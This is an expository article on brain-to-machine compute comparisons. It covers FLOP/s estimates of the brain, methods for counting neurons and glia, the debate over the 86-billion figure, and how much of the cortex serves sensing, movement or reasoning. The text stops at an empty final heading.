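# How much of the human brain serves reasoning: glia, the cerebellum, the autonomic nervous system and brain-to-machine comparisons

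## What a brain-to-machine comparison counts

The human brain contains about 170 billion cells. According to figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, roughly half are neurons, which carry the brain's fast electrical signals, and most of the others are glia, the non-neuronal cells native to nervous tissue. Together, these cells sense the world, move the body, keep its temperature and blood pressure steady, and think.

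A brain-to-machine comparison expresses some of the brain's activity as a number, usually operations per second, and sets it beside the same number for a computer. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people have always likened the brain to the most advanced machinery of their day. Researchers now use the figures to forecast when computers might match people at various tasks, or to guess how many artificial minds a given stock of chips could run. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing which cells to count and knowing what they do.

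### Neurons, synapses and glia

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long projection that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep charged atoms at different concentrations inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon.

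The axon ends in branches, and most of these meet other neurons at synapses. At a typical synapse, a small gap separates the two cells. The arriving spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap and shift the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Modellers usually represent the expected size of that shift with one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with experience, which is one way the brain learns. Release is also a matter of chance. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, cites release probabilities from below 10% to above 90% at different sites.

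A neuron can have thousands of input partners and thousands of output partners, many of them far away. Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe this arrangement as a relay, in which each neuron extracts something from its input and passes it on, until the last neurons make muscle fibres contract.

Unlike neurons, glia do not send spikes down axons. The main types are astrocytes, which contact blood vessels and very many synapses; oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals; the precursors of oligodendrocytes; and microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. For a long time neuroscientists thought glia mostly did maintenance, but Carlsmith notes that they may also take part in performing the brain's tasks.

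### FLOP/s

Brain-to-machine comparisons usually measure the computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation.

Even a computer's FLOP/s figure depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, as about 6×10¹³ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 4×10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers, more than sixty times as many. Low precision is probably the right choice for the brain. Carlsmith collects estimates of how precisely a synapse's strength can be set, most of them no more than a few bits, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough.

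FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed at which a machine can move data, which can matter more than the speed of its arithmetic. When the modeller Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### The multiplication

The simplest estimate of the brain's computing power has three factors:

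**operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike**

"Spikes per second" means the average firing rate of a neuron, and "operations per spike" means the arithmetic needed each time a spike arrives at one synapse. With round numbers:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
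| **Product, in FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

These are Carlsmith's inputs, and each has a different standing.

The synapse count comes from multiplying roughly 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is based on only four brains, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues for a range of 61 to 99 billion. That uncertainty is too small to matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

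The average firing rate is lower than many people expect. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used averages of 10 or 100. The best argument against such high averages is the brain's limited energy supply. Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 analysis by Peter Lennie, who worked out how much energy each spike uses and arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. On Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, perhaps because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses a mean rate of 0.7 spikes per second with the same range of synapses, which gives 7×10¹³ to 7×10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, within the range above.

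The third factor, the number of operations per spike, can't be measured because it depends on the model. If a spike simply adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, one addition is enough. But the effect of a real spike rises and decays over some milliseconds, and a model that includes this needs more arithmetic. One published estimate allows 40 operations for it, and the hundredfold range leaves room for this kind of detail. The low and high results therefore differ by four powers of ten, two from biological quantities and two from the choice of how much detail to model.

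A full estimate also includes the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. Over 10¹¹ neurons, that again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so including it doesn't change the order of magnitude. Learning also has to be included, and Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits in the same range, though he is less confident about this.

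The formula also implicitly assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond, including idle ones, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and the total number of operations would depend on how many each update takes. Whether a simulation needs to update idle synapses is an engineering question, and Carlsmith leans towards the view that doing so is just inefficient programming.

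Carlsmith argues that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to write. The figure does not measure the brain's speed in the way that a chip's specification measures a chip's, because the brain performs no floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only existing bridge is steel. You might work out a number of bricks that would do the steel bridge's job, but you would not know the smallest number that would, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no clear answer. Other papers use a brain figure more loosely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), for instance, adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent" and describes it as a deliberately rough yardstick.

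### Three assumptions

The multiplication includes every synapse in the brain, whether or not it serves thought. Naive versions of the comparison add three assumptions, usually unstated, to get from the product to a claim about human intelligence.

Some brain-to-machine comparisons count every neuron as if it served reasoning. *Hostages* (2026), a recent example, compares the neurons and synapses of the whole brain with the 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers, often likened to synapses) of the largest artificial networks to assess whether machines can substitute for human thinking. The paper calls this comparison crude, and one reason to agree is that the brain's totals include neurons and synapses used for things other than thinking. Shiller argues that large parts of the brain maintain the body or handle sensation and movement, so a whole-brain figure may overstate what a mind requires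 by a factor of ten or possibly more.

The strength of the objection depends on the question. Carlsmith asks what would suffice for any cognitive task the brain can perform. Many of those tasks involve seeing, so his estimate should include the visual system, though an estimate of reasoning alone may not need to.

Excluding synaptic events that don't serve reasoning may also lower the result less than expected. Removing half of them turns 10¹⁵ into 5×10¹⁴, a small change compared with a range of four powers of ten. To lower the result by one power of ten, 90% of the events would have to serve something other than reasoning. The formula counts synapses and spikes, so the number of neurons affects the result only through these. A region packed with neurons that have few synapses each, or that seldom fire, therefore contributes less than its number of neurons suggests.

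**The formula assumes that only neurons compute.** It has no term for glia or for the chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains in software, describes the functional importance of both as still poorly understood. If glia do compute, the formula's result is too low.

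Carlsmith points out that a mechanism can be important to what the brain does and still take little compute to model. He guesses that signalling outside the standard neuronal kind adds little to the total, because each such mechanism is slower, less precise in space, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than spikes through synapses. So evidence that glia affect memory, for example, would not by itself show that the estimate needs to rise. Showing that would also require knowing how many distinct signals glia send and how fast.

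A larger count does not necessarily mean more intelligence, although that assumption appears in both scientific and popular writing. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain* suggests, citing work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, that superior human abilities "might simply reflect" the largest total number of neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) later reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* says the human brain has about 300 times as many connections as ChatGPT-4, but adds that competence is unlikely to be purely a matter of size, since a bee does complex things with about 100,000 neurons.

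The elephant is not a decisive counterexample to the idea, because 97.5% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for tuning movement. Someone who drops the first assumption and holds that cerebellar neurons do not serve reasoning can keep a version of the third by counting only neurons outside the cerebellum. But anyone who thinks all neurons count equally towards intelligence has to explain why elephants are not more intelligent than people.

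### Four kinds of work

To test the first assumption one has to say what else neurons might be doing. It helps to separate four kinds of work:

- **Sensing** turns light, sound, touch and the like into neural signals and works out what they indicate about the surroundings.
- **Moving** selects, times and corrects the contractions of muscles.
- **Regulating the body** keeps internal conditions such as blood pressure and temperature within limits, a task physiologists call homeostasis.
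- **Reasoning** covers inference, planning, calculation and the use of language and memory to solve a problem.

One of Carlsmith's examples of a cognitive task is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. A programmer doing this needs her brainstem to keep her breathing, but the circuits that control breathing do the same job whether her code is right or wrong. For an estimate, a reasonable test is to count a circuit only if its signals depend on the content of the problem and affect the answer.

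The four headings classify kinds of work rather than regions or cells, and the same circuit can do several kinds. One reason is that a neuron sends the same spikes to perhaps thousands of others, some of which could help guide the hand while others help recognise a word. Another is that some operations are useful in every kind of work. Predicting what comes next, for example, helps in both catching a ball and following an argument. Carlsmith reports that the visual cortex, which receives and begins to process signals from the eyes, is also involved in motor processing, prediction and learning, and that the idea of cortical regions highly specialised for particular tasks seems to have lost favour among neuroscientists. Even the retina, at the start of the visual pathway, anticipates motion and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear.

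If a brain region serves both sensing and reasoning, its neurons count toward both, so the shares for the four kinds of work can add up to more than 100%. Subtracting the sensory share then also removes some of the neurons used for reasoning.

Carlsmith writes that the high-level task of most neural circuits is also unknown, outside the systems closest to the senses and muscles. Better instruments may not be enough to identify these tasks. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore leave open whether a modeller could isolate the cortex or the cerebellum from the rest of the nervous system.

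### Which parts are neurons and which are not

People tend to group glia, the cerebellum and the autonomic nervous system as the parts that a count of "thinking neurons" leaves out, though only glia are non-neuronal.

The cerebellum consists largely of neurons, which are already included in the figure of 86 billion and make up most of it. It is unclear whether an estimate of how much of the brain serves reasoning should leave them out. Shiller thinks it should, calling the cerebellum largely irrelevant to mindedness, though there is a good deal of research against this view.

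The autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, blood vessels, gut and glands, also works through neurons. Many of their cell bodies lie outside the skull in clusters called ganglia, so a count of brain cells excludes them. The count does include neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which direct the system. As with the cerebellum's neurons, it is unclear how much these serve reasoning, but there are far fewer of them.

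Any correction for glia would raise the estimate, because neuron counts leave them out. The formula has no obvious place to add them. Multiplying by the number of glial cells would be meaningless without some idea of how often a glial cell signals and how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the effect.

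## How many cells the brain has and where they are

The brain has too many cells to count one by one, so researchers count a small sample and scale up. Most modern figures come from two methods. In stereology, researchers sample thin slices in which the cells are still in place. With the isotropic fractionator, the source of the figure of 86 billion neurons, they grind the tissue into a liquid and sample that.

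### Counting cells in slices

For a stereological count, a researcher cuts the tissue into slices, takes one slice in every ten, say, and stains it so that the cells show up under a microscope. She then examines small boxes of tissue at regular points across each slice, focusing down through each box and counting the cells inside. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, used boxes 40 micrometres square and 10 micrometres deep. The total follows from the fraction of the tissue that the boxes cover:

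**total cells = cells counted ÷ (fraction of slices × fraction of area × fraction of thickness)**

Estimates of cell numbers can be based on tiny samples. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, describe counts of four human brains without their cerebella. In one brain, the team examined 1 slice in 200, and 1/50,000 of each slice's area and 38% of its thickness, or about one part in 26 million of the tissue. They counted 325 neurons, which scales up to 8.6 billion in one hemisphere and about 17 billion in both.

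According to *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis*, a nucleus that the knife cuts in two appears in both neighbouring slices and may be counted twice, an error that grows with the size of the nucleus relative to the slice. Stereologists avoid this by counting a cell only if the top of its nucleus comes into focus inside the box, which can happen only once per cell. The knife can also destroy cells at the cut surface, and the slices shrink during preparation. Miller and colleagues cut slices 50 micrometres thick, which had shrunk to about 17 by the time they counted the cells. Uniform shrinkage does little harm, but if the cells end up crowded towards one surface, a box in the middle of the slice gives the wrong density. Small neurons can also be mistaken for glia in the standard stain, according to *Distinction of Neurons, Glia and Endothelial Cells in the Cerebral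 Cortex*.

The biggest problem with using stereology to count the cells in a whole brain is that they are so unevenly spread. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, interviewed for BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018), compared the task to running a poll without knowing how people are distributed. Stereology works well on a small, uniform structure, but the density of neurons across the brain can change from one millimetre to the next.

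### Counting cells in liquid

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005 to get round this problem. It works as follows:

1. Preserve the brain in a fixative, cut it into the regions of interest and chop these into pieces.
2. Grind the pieces in a detergent solution, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
3. Shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly through it.
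4. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, count the nuclei in a small known volume, and multiply up to the full volume. Since nearly every cell has one nucleus, this gives the number of cells.
5. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share of them carry it. That share gives the number of neurons, and the remainder are non-neuronal cells.

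Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) needed four to six weeks to count the cells in each human brain for *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*.

The unevenness of the tissue no longer matters, but the method has other sources of error. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* that grinding may destroy some nuclei, which would make the count too low. The regional totals depend on accurate dissection, and grinding destroys all information about how the cells were arranged.

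The antibody also misses some kinds of neuron, which then count as non-neuronal. The best-known example is the Purkinje cell, the large neuron that carries signals out of the cerebellum's cortex. This error is probably small. Walløe and colleagues cite a count of 28 million Purkinje cells, less than 0.05% of the cerebellum's neurons. More importantly, the non-neuronal count includes blood vessel cells as well as glia, so it gives only an upper limit on the number of glia.

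Miller and colleagues compared the two methods on the primary visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. Stereology on the left hemisphere gave 961 million cells, 695 million of them neurons. The fractionator on the right hemisphere gave 998 million cells, 652 million of them neurons. The results agree closely for methods with such different weaknesses, but they come from one animal and one region of cortex. Published counts of the human cerebellum agree much less well.

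### The 2009 count

Azevedo and colleagues used the fractionator on the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes and had no cognitive impairment. The brains contained an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion non-neuronal cells. The ± figures are standard deviations, which describe how much the four brains differed.

| Region | Mass | Neurons | Non-neuronal cells | Non-neuronal cells per neuron |
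|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 1,233 g (82%) | 16.3 billion (19%) | 60.8 billion (72%) | 3.8 |
| Cerebellum | 154 g (10%) | 69.0 billion (80%) | 16.0 billion (19%) | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain | 118 g (8%) | 0.7 billion (under 1%) | 7.7 billion (9%) | 11.4 |
| **Whole brain** | **1,509 g** | **86.1 billion** | **84.6 billion** | **1.0** |

The cortex makes up most of the brain's mass, but the cerebellum contains most of its neurons. A gram of cerebellum contains about 450 million neurons, compared with about 13 million in a gram of cortex with its white matter. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cerebellum's granule cells, which are tiny. These cells also have few synapses each, so the cerebellum's share of the brain's synapses is smaller than its share of neurons. Excluding the cerebellum from an estimate of the neurons that serve reasoning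 leaves about 17 billion.

Within the cortex, too, a region's size is an unreliable guide to how many neurons it has. Walløe and colleagues report around 70 million neurons per cubic centimetre in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, and around 36 million in the frontal lobe. The frontal lobe still has the most neurons of the four lobes, about a third of the total, because it is much larger.

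The "rest of the brain" consists of the basal ganglia, the thalamus and hypothalamus, and the upper brainstem. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because pathologists had not cut all the brains at the same level. The count therefore excludes neurons in the medulla's circuits that control breathing and heart rate. The antibody also misses some brainstem neurons. But the number of missing neurons can't be large relative to the whole brain. Even if every cell counted in the rest of the brain were a neuron, these would make up only 5% of the brain's cells.

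### Is it really 86 billion?

The mathematician Alain Goriely challenged the figure in the journal *Brain*. From the published average, standard deviation and range, Goriely worked out the four individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then asked how far the average of four brains might lie from the average for everyone. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval is

**sample average ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n)**

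where n is the number of brains and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. For four brains t is about 3.18, so the interval is 86 ± 13, or 73 to 99 billion.

Even that may be too narrow. Azevedo and colleagues say they included the 71-year-old's brain because its cell count was similar to the others'. Choosing a brain partly by its cell count makes the sample look more uniform than the population.

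Goriely's more serious objection concerns a second set of counts. In 2013 Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62 and 72 billion neurons, averaging 67 billion. The highest count was below the lowest of the men's. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their counts up in proportion to brain weight would raise the average to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, so Goriely doubts the correction is justified.

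Sex and age don't seem to explain the gap either. Walløe and colleagues report stereological counts from 94 Danish brains. Men had about 23 billion neurons in the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) and women about 19 billion, and the number declined by roughly 10% between the ages of 18 and 93. Differences of that size would account for perhaps a third of the 19-billion-neuron gap between the two averages. The rest could reflect chance, differences in the cerebellum, or an unnoticed change in how the laboratory processed the brains.

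Lent (2025) replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, which defends the figure. He answers the criticism of the sample size by stressing how complicated it is to work with human brains after death. He also emphasizes the need for markers that identify cell types reliably, and recommends using neuron numbers with caution. The practical difficulties are a good reason for the small sample, but "around 86 billion" is still less certain for people in general than for the four brains in the 2009 sample.

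Both men were arguing about fractionator counts, and stereology gives higher totals. Walløe and colleagues cite a stereological study of 19 men that found 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, 40 billion more than fractionator counts gave there. Adding the 23 billion neurons of the male neocortex gives about 132 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, acknowledged that recent stereological counts of the parts would add up to more than 120 billion. So the published evidence is compatible with averages from about 60 billion to about 130 billion neurons, a wider range than Goriely's.

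There is natural variation as well. Among the 94 Danes, the number of neurons in the neocortex ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion.

Estimates of the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons vary less than estimates of the total. The share is 80% by the fractionator and about 83% by stereology, so whether cerebellar neurons serve reasoning matters equally under both methods.

### Ten glia for every neuron

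Until recently, textbooks commonly stated that the brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists and found that most believed these numbers, but none could name an original source. Lent had himself titled a textbook *One Hundred Billion Neurons*. He recounts in IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have* that a postdoc in the laboratory then asked him for the evidence, and they searched the literature but found no sound evidence.

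In *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (2016), von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel reviewed 150 years of cell counting. They concluded that studies of stained tissue had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell to one neuron, with 40 to 130 billion glia in the whole brain. The estimate of a trillion glia had persisted for half a century despite this evidence.

Some deep structures have ten or more glia per neuron. Herculano-Houzel cites 17 in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and 12 in the ventral pallidum, part of the basal ganglia. But the cortex and cerebellum have far lower ratios. For the whole brain to average ten to one, the remaining structures, less than a tenth of its mass, would have to hold nearly a trillion glia. Azevedo and colleagues found about 8 billion cells of all kinds there.

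Some glia researchers were slow to accept the correction. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* reported that calculations about DNA levels during development had convinced Ben Barres, a leading figure in the field, that glia made up at least 80% of the brain's cells. With 86 billion neurons, that would mean at least 340 billion glia, more than twice the top of the range that von Bartheld and colleagues found. Direct counts are better evidence than an inference from DNA levels, and counts by both main methods are far below his figure.

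### Glia by region and type

The fractionator can't distinguish glia from blood vessel cells, so if the brain has one non-neuronal cell per neuron, it has fewer than one glial cell per neuron, though how many fewer is uncertain. Herculano-Houzel told BrainFacts that cells lining the blood vessels make up perhaps 20% of non-neuronal cells. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues individually identified 13,473 cells in three-dimensional images of temporal cortex from three people, and classed 36% of the non-neuronal cells as vascular. If shares of 20% to 36% held throughout the brain, it would contain roughly 54 to 68 billion glia. The higher share comes from a few small samples of grey matter, the part of the cortex that contains the neurons' cell bodies, so it may not hold elsewhere in the brain.

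Within that grey matter, Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found 1.5 glia per neuron, or 2.3 non-neuronal cells per neuron when they included vascular cells. Azevedo and colleagues had found 1.5 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the grey matter of the whole cortex. The number of glia per neuron also varies with depth. The outermost of the cortex's six layers had about five glia per neuron, and the layer just beneath it had 0.5.

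It is tempting to read a high ratio as a sign that glia do more in that region. Azevedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They propose that during early development, dividing glial cells spread among the neurons until they fill the available space. Since glia are roughly the same size everywhere, their number then depends mainly on the volume of tissue, and the ratio depends mainly on how large the neurons are. This fits the cerebellum, which has a low ratio even though its non-neuronal cells are packed at least as densely as those elsewhere. Its neurons are simply very small and very numerous. (The exact ratio there is unsettled. An older stereological count found at least 25 neurons per glial cell, whereas the fractionator gives about four neurons per non-neuronal cell.)

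The cortex's overall ratio is high for a different reason, which is that its white matter contains few neuronal cell bodies. White matter consists largely of axons, many wrapped in myelin, that connect distant regions. By Azevedo and colleagues' figures, the cortex's grey matter makes up 42% of the brain's mass and the white matter beneath it 40%. *The Networking Brain*, a review, puts all white matter at about half of the brain's volume. The white matter under the cortex holds about 70% of the cortex's non-neuronal cells, or roughly 40 billion, which is about half of all the non-neuronal cells in the brain. Stereology supports the overall picture. Walløe and colleagues counted 69 billion glia and 19 billion neurons in their four brains without cerebella, or 3.6 glia per neuron.

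The best available breakdown by type covers only the neocortex. Walløe and colleagues give these averages for 18 women and 13 men:

| Cell type | Women | Men | Share of glia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligodendrocytes | 21.0 billion | 28.8 billion | about 75% |
| Astrocytes | 4.8 billion | 7.8 billion | 17–20% |
| Microglia | 1.8 billion | 2.0 billion | 5–6% |

Astrocytes, the glia researchers most often credit with a part in computation, are a minority of glia, and neurons in the neocortex outnumber them by three or four to one. The study did not count the precursors of oligodendrocytes separately, so those cells must be included in the other rows. The proportions probably differ elsewhere in the brain. *The Networking Brain* gives microglia as about 10% of all cells in the central nervous system, well above their share in the neocortex.

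## How much of the cerebral cortex serves the senses and movement

*Length of the Neurogenic Period* reports estimates of 16 to 26 billion neurons for the cortex, with the fractionator's at the low end. Because the estimates vary, it helps to work out each function's share of the cortex first and then convert it to a number of neurons.

Anatomists usually start with the primary areas. Primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, is the main entry point to the cortex for signals from the eyes. Touch and hearing have their own primary areas, and primary motor cortex sends commands down the spinal cord. Association cortex is everything that is neither primarily sensory nor primarily motor. The boundary is hard to draw because primary visual cortex passes signals on to many other areas, some of which respond to motion or to faces. Whether these count as "visual" or "association" areas is partly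 a matter of definition, and the choice changes how billions of neurons are classified.

### Counting areas

Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a widely used map of the cortex in 2016. They combined several kinds of brain scan to measure the cortex's thickness, its myelin content, its activity during tasks and the connections between its regions. As *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* explains, they calculated how sharply each measure changed along the cortical surface and drew borders where several changed sharply at the same place. The map averages data from 210 healthy young adults and has 180 areas in each hemisphere. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* reports that 97 of these were new.

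*Individual Cortical Entropy Profile* sorts the 360 areas into seven networks, which are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests in a scanner. The visual network has 59 areas. The somatomotor network has 52, which serve movement and touch and include much of the cortex for hearing. Together, these two networks contain 31% of the areas. The other 249 belong to association networks.

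That would leave more than two-thirds of the cortex for association. But the areas differ greatly in size, and neurons are not evenly spread among them.

### Counting neurons

Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, counted neurons along the length of one hemisphere. They used an industrial deli slicer to cut the right cortex of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick, and counted the neurons in each slice with the fractionator. Some tissue stuck to the blade, so the total is too low, but the shares of the total should be sound if every slice lost about the same amount. The last column below shows those shares applied to 16 billion neurons.

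| Region | Share of grey matter | Share of neurons | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal (everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bridge between the hemispheres) | 10.0% | 7.6% | 1.2 billion |
| "Dorsal" (behind that, above the temporal lobe) | 32.9% | 27.1% | 4.3 billion |
| Temporal | 14.0% | 11.8% | 1.9 billion |
| Insula | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.2 billion |
| "Parietal" | 18.7% | 19.1% | 3.1 billion |
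| "Occipital" | 22.9% | 33.3% | 5.3 billion |

The occipital region has a third of the cortex's neurons but less than a quarter of the grey matter. Primary visual cortex is the densest part, with about 58,000 neurons per milligram, compared with about 18,000 in prefrontal cortex.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the occipital third as the share that mainly serves vision, but this is only approximate. They didn't identify functional areas, and they set the region's front border after looking at the data, at the point behind which every slice had unusually many neurons for its volume. The region covers more than 5 centimetres at the back of the brain, so it probably includes some cortex that isn't mainly visual. It also leaves out visual areas further forward in the temporal lobe, so the two errors partly cancel. A larger concern is that all the figures come from one hemisphere of one person.

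Primary visual cortex accounts for little of this third. Ribeiro and colleagues cite estimates that it makes up only 1.5% of human grey matter. Even with more than twice the average density of neurons, it would hold only about 4% of cortical neurons, or 0.6 billion. In other primates, it holds 36% on average. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the share of cortical neurons serving vision has stayed near a third, but that in humans these neurons are spread over more areas.

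### How the definition changes the answer

Movement is harder to separate out because slices through the middle of the brain contain motor, touch and association cortex together. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts primary motor cortex at 15% of the frontal lobe's neurons, which is about 5% of the cortex's, or 0.8 billion. The only figure for the whole somatomotor network is its share of cortical areas, which is 14% by number. Neurons in the middle of the brain are less densely packed than average, so the network's share of neurons is probably nearer 11%.

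These figures give very different answers depending on what counts as sensory or motor:

| Definition of "sensory or motor" | Share of cortical neurons | Neurons left over |
|---|---|---|
| Primary areas only | roughly 10–20% | 13–14 billion |
| Visual and somatomotor networks, if neurons followed the number of areas | 31% | 11 billion |
| Occipital region plus somatomotor network | about 45% | 9 billion |
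| Everything except narrowly defined prefrontal cortex | 92% | 1.2 billion |

The third row is the most reasonable way to separate the kinds of work, because it includes the later stages of vision and uses actual neuron counts for the largest item. By this definition, about 5 billion neurons serve vision, 2 billion serve movement and the other senses, and 9 billion are in association cortex. The definition in the first row counts recognizing a face as thought, and the one in the last row counts only prefrontal cortex as serving thought.

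Discussions of human intelligence give special attention to the prefrontal cortex because it has a role in planning and control and looks unusually large in people. The review *The prefrontal cortex* cites the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's estimate that it covers up to 29% of the cortex's surface in humans, compared with 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. However, *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

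Part of the disagreement is about where prefrontal cortex ends. The 2013 count defines it as the cortex in front of the corpus callosum. This definition is easy to apply to a sliced brain, but it assigns the rear part of prefrontal cortex to the "dorsal" region. *The uniqueness of the human brain* uses a wider definition that includes the areas for preparing movements, and gives prefrontal cortex 85% of the frontal lobe's neurons. That is 4.6 billion neurons, or 29% of the cortex's total, and almost four times the number under the narrower definition. Even if prefrontal cortex had the same share of cortical neurons in every primate species, humans would still have the most prefrontal neurons, because the human cortex has more neurons in total than any other primate's.

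A region with a small share of the cortex's neurons may still have a large share of its connections. Ribeiro and colleagues cite evidence that neurons have the largest dendritic trees in prefrontal cortex and the smallest in occipital cortex. They also infer from a model of how white matter scales that a larger fraction of prefrontal neurons connect to distant regions. If neurons with smaller trees have fewer synapses, vision accounts for less than a third of the cortex's synapses.

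### Planning regions inside motor cortex

Even primary motor cortex, the clearest case of a single-purpose area, turns out to have mixed functions. Textbooks show it as a continuous map of the body from foot to face, the "homunculus", which the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield drew after stimulating patients' brains with electrodes. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that other regions interrupt this map.

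Researchers scanned seven adults at rest for about 3 to 30 hours each and looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell together. In the motor cortex, the zones for the foot, hand and mouth were each linked mainly to the matching zone in the other hemisphere and to the neighbouring touch cortex. Between these zones were three regions with strong links to one another and to the cingulo-opercular network, a set of areas that helps to start and control deliberate actions. The pattern appeared in all seven adults and in averaged scans from three much larger studies.

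Two of the adults then made 25 different movements in the scanner. Moving a hand or foot activated only the matching zone, but tensing the abdomen or raising an eyebrow activated several of the in-between regions at once. In a second task, the participants saw which hand or foot movements to prepare, waited, and moved when a symbol turned green. Unlike the foot, hand and mouth zones, the in-between regions were more active during planning than during movement. The preprint *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) reports the same pattern in healthy adults, with activation 3.4 times as strong at the cue as during movement.

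Gordon and colleagues propose that these regions coordinate whole-body actions and prepare the internal organs for them, for example by raising the heart rate before exertion. The evidence that they prepare the organs is less direct and comes largely from earlier work in macaques that traced connections from the front part of motor cortex to the stomach and to the adrenal medulla, which releases adrenaline. The scans suggest that macaques have matching regions in about the same place, but don't show human motor cortex controlling an organ.

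So part of motor cortex helps to plan actions, though planning to rotate a wrist is very different from working out a proof. Counting all of the in-between regions as reasoning would barely change the 9 billion, because they are only a part of primary motor cortex, which has about 0.8 billion neurons.

### A billion bits in and ten bits out

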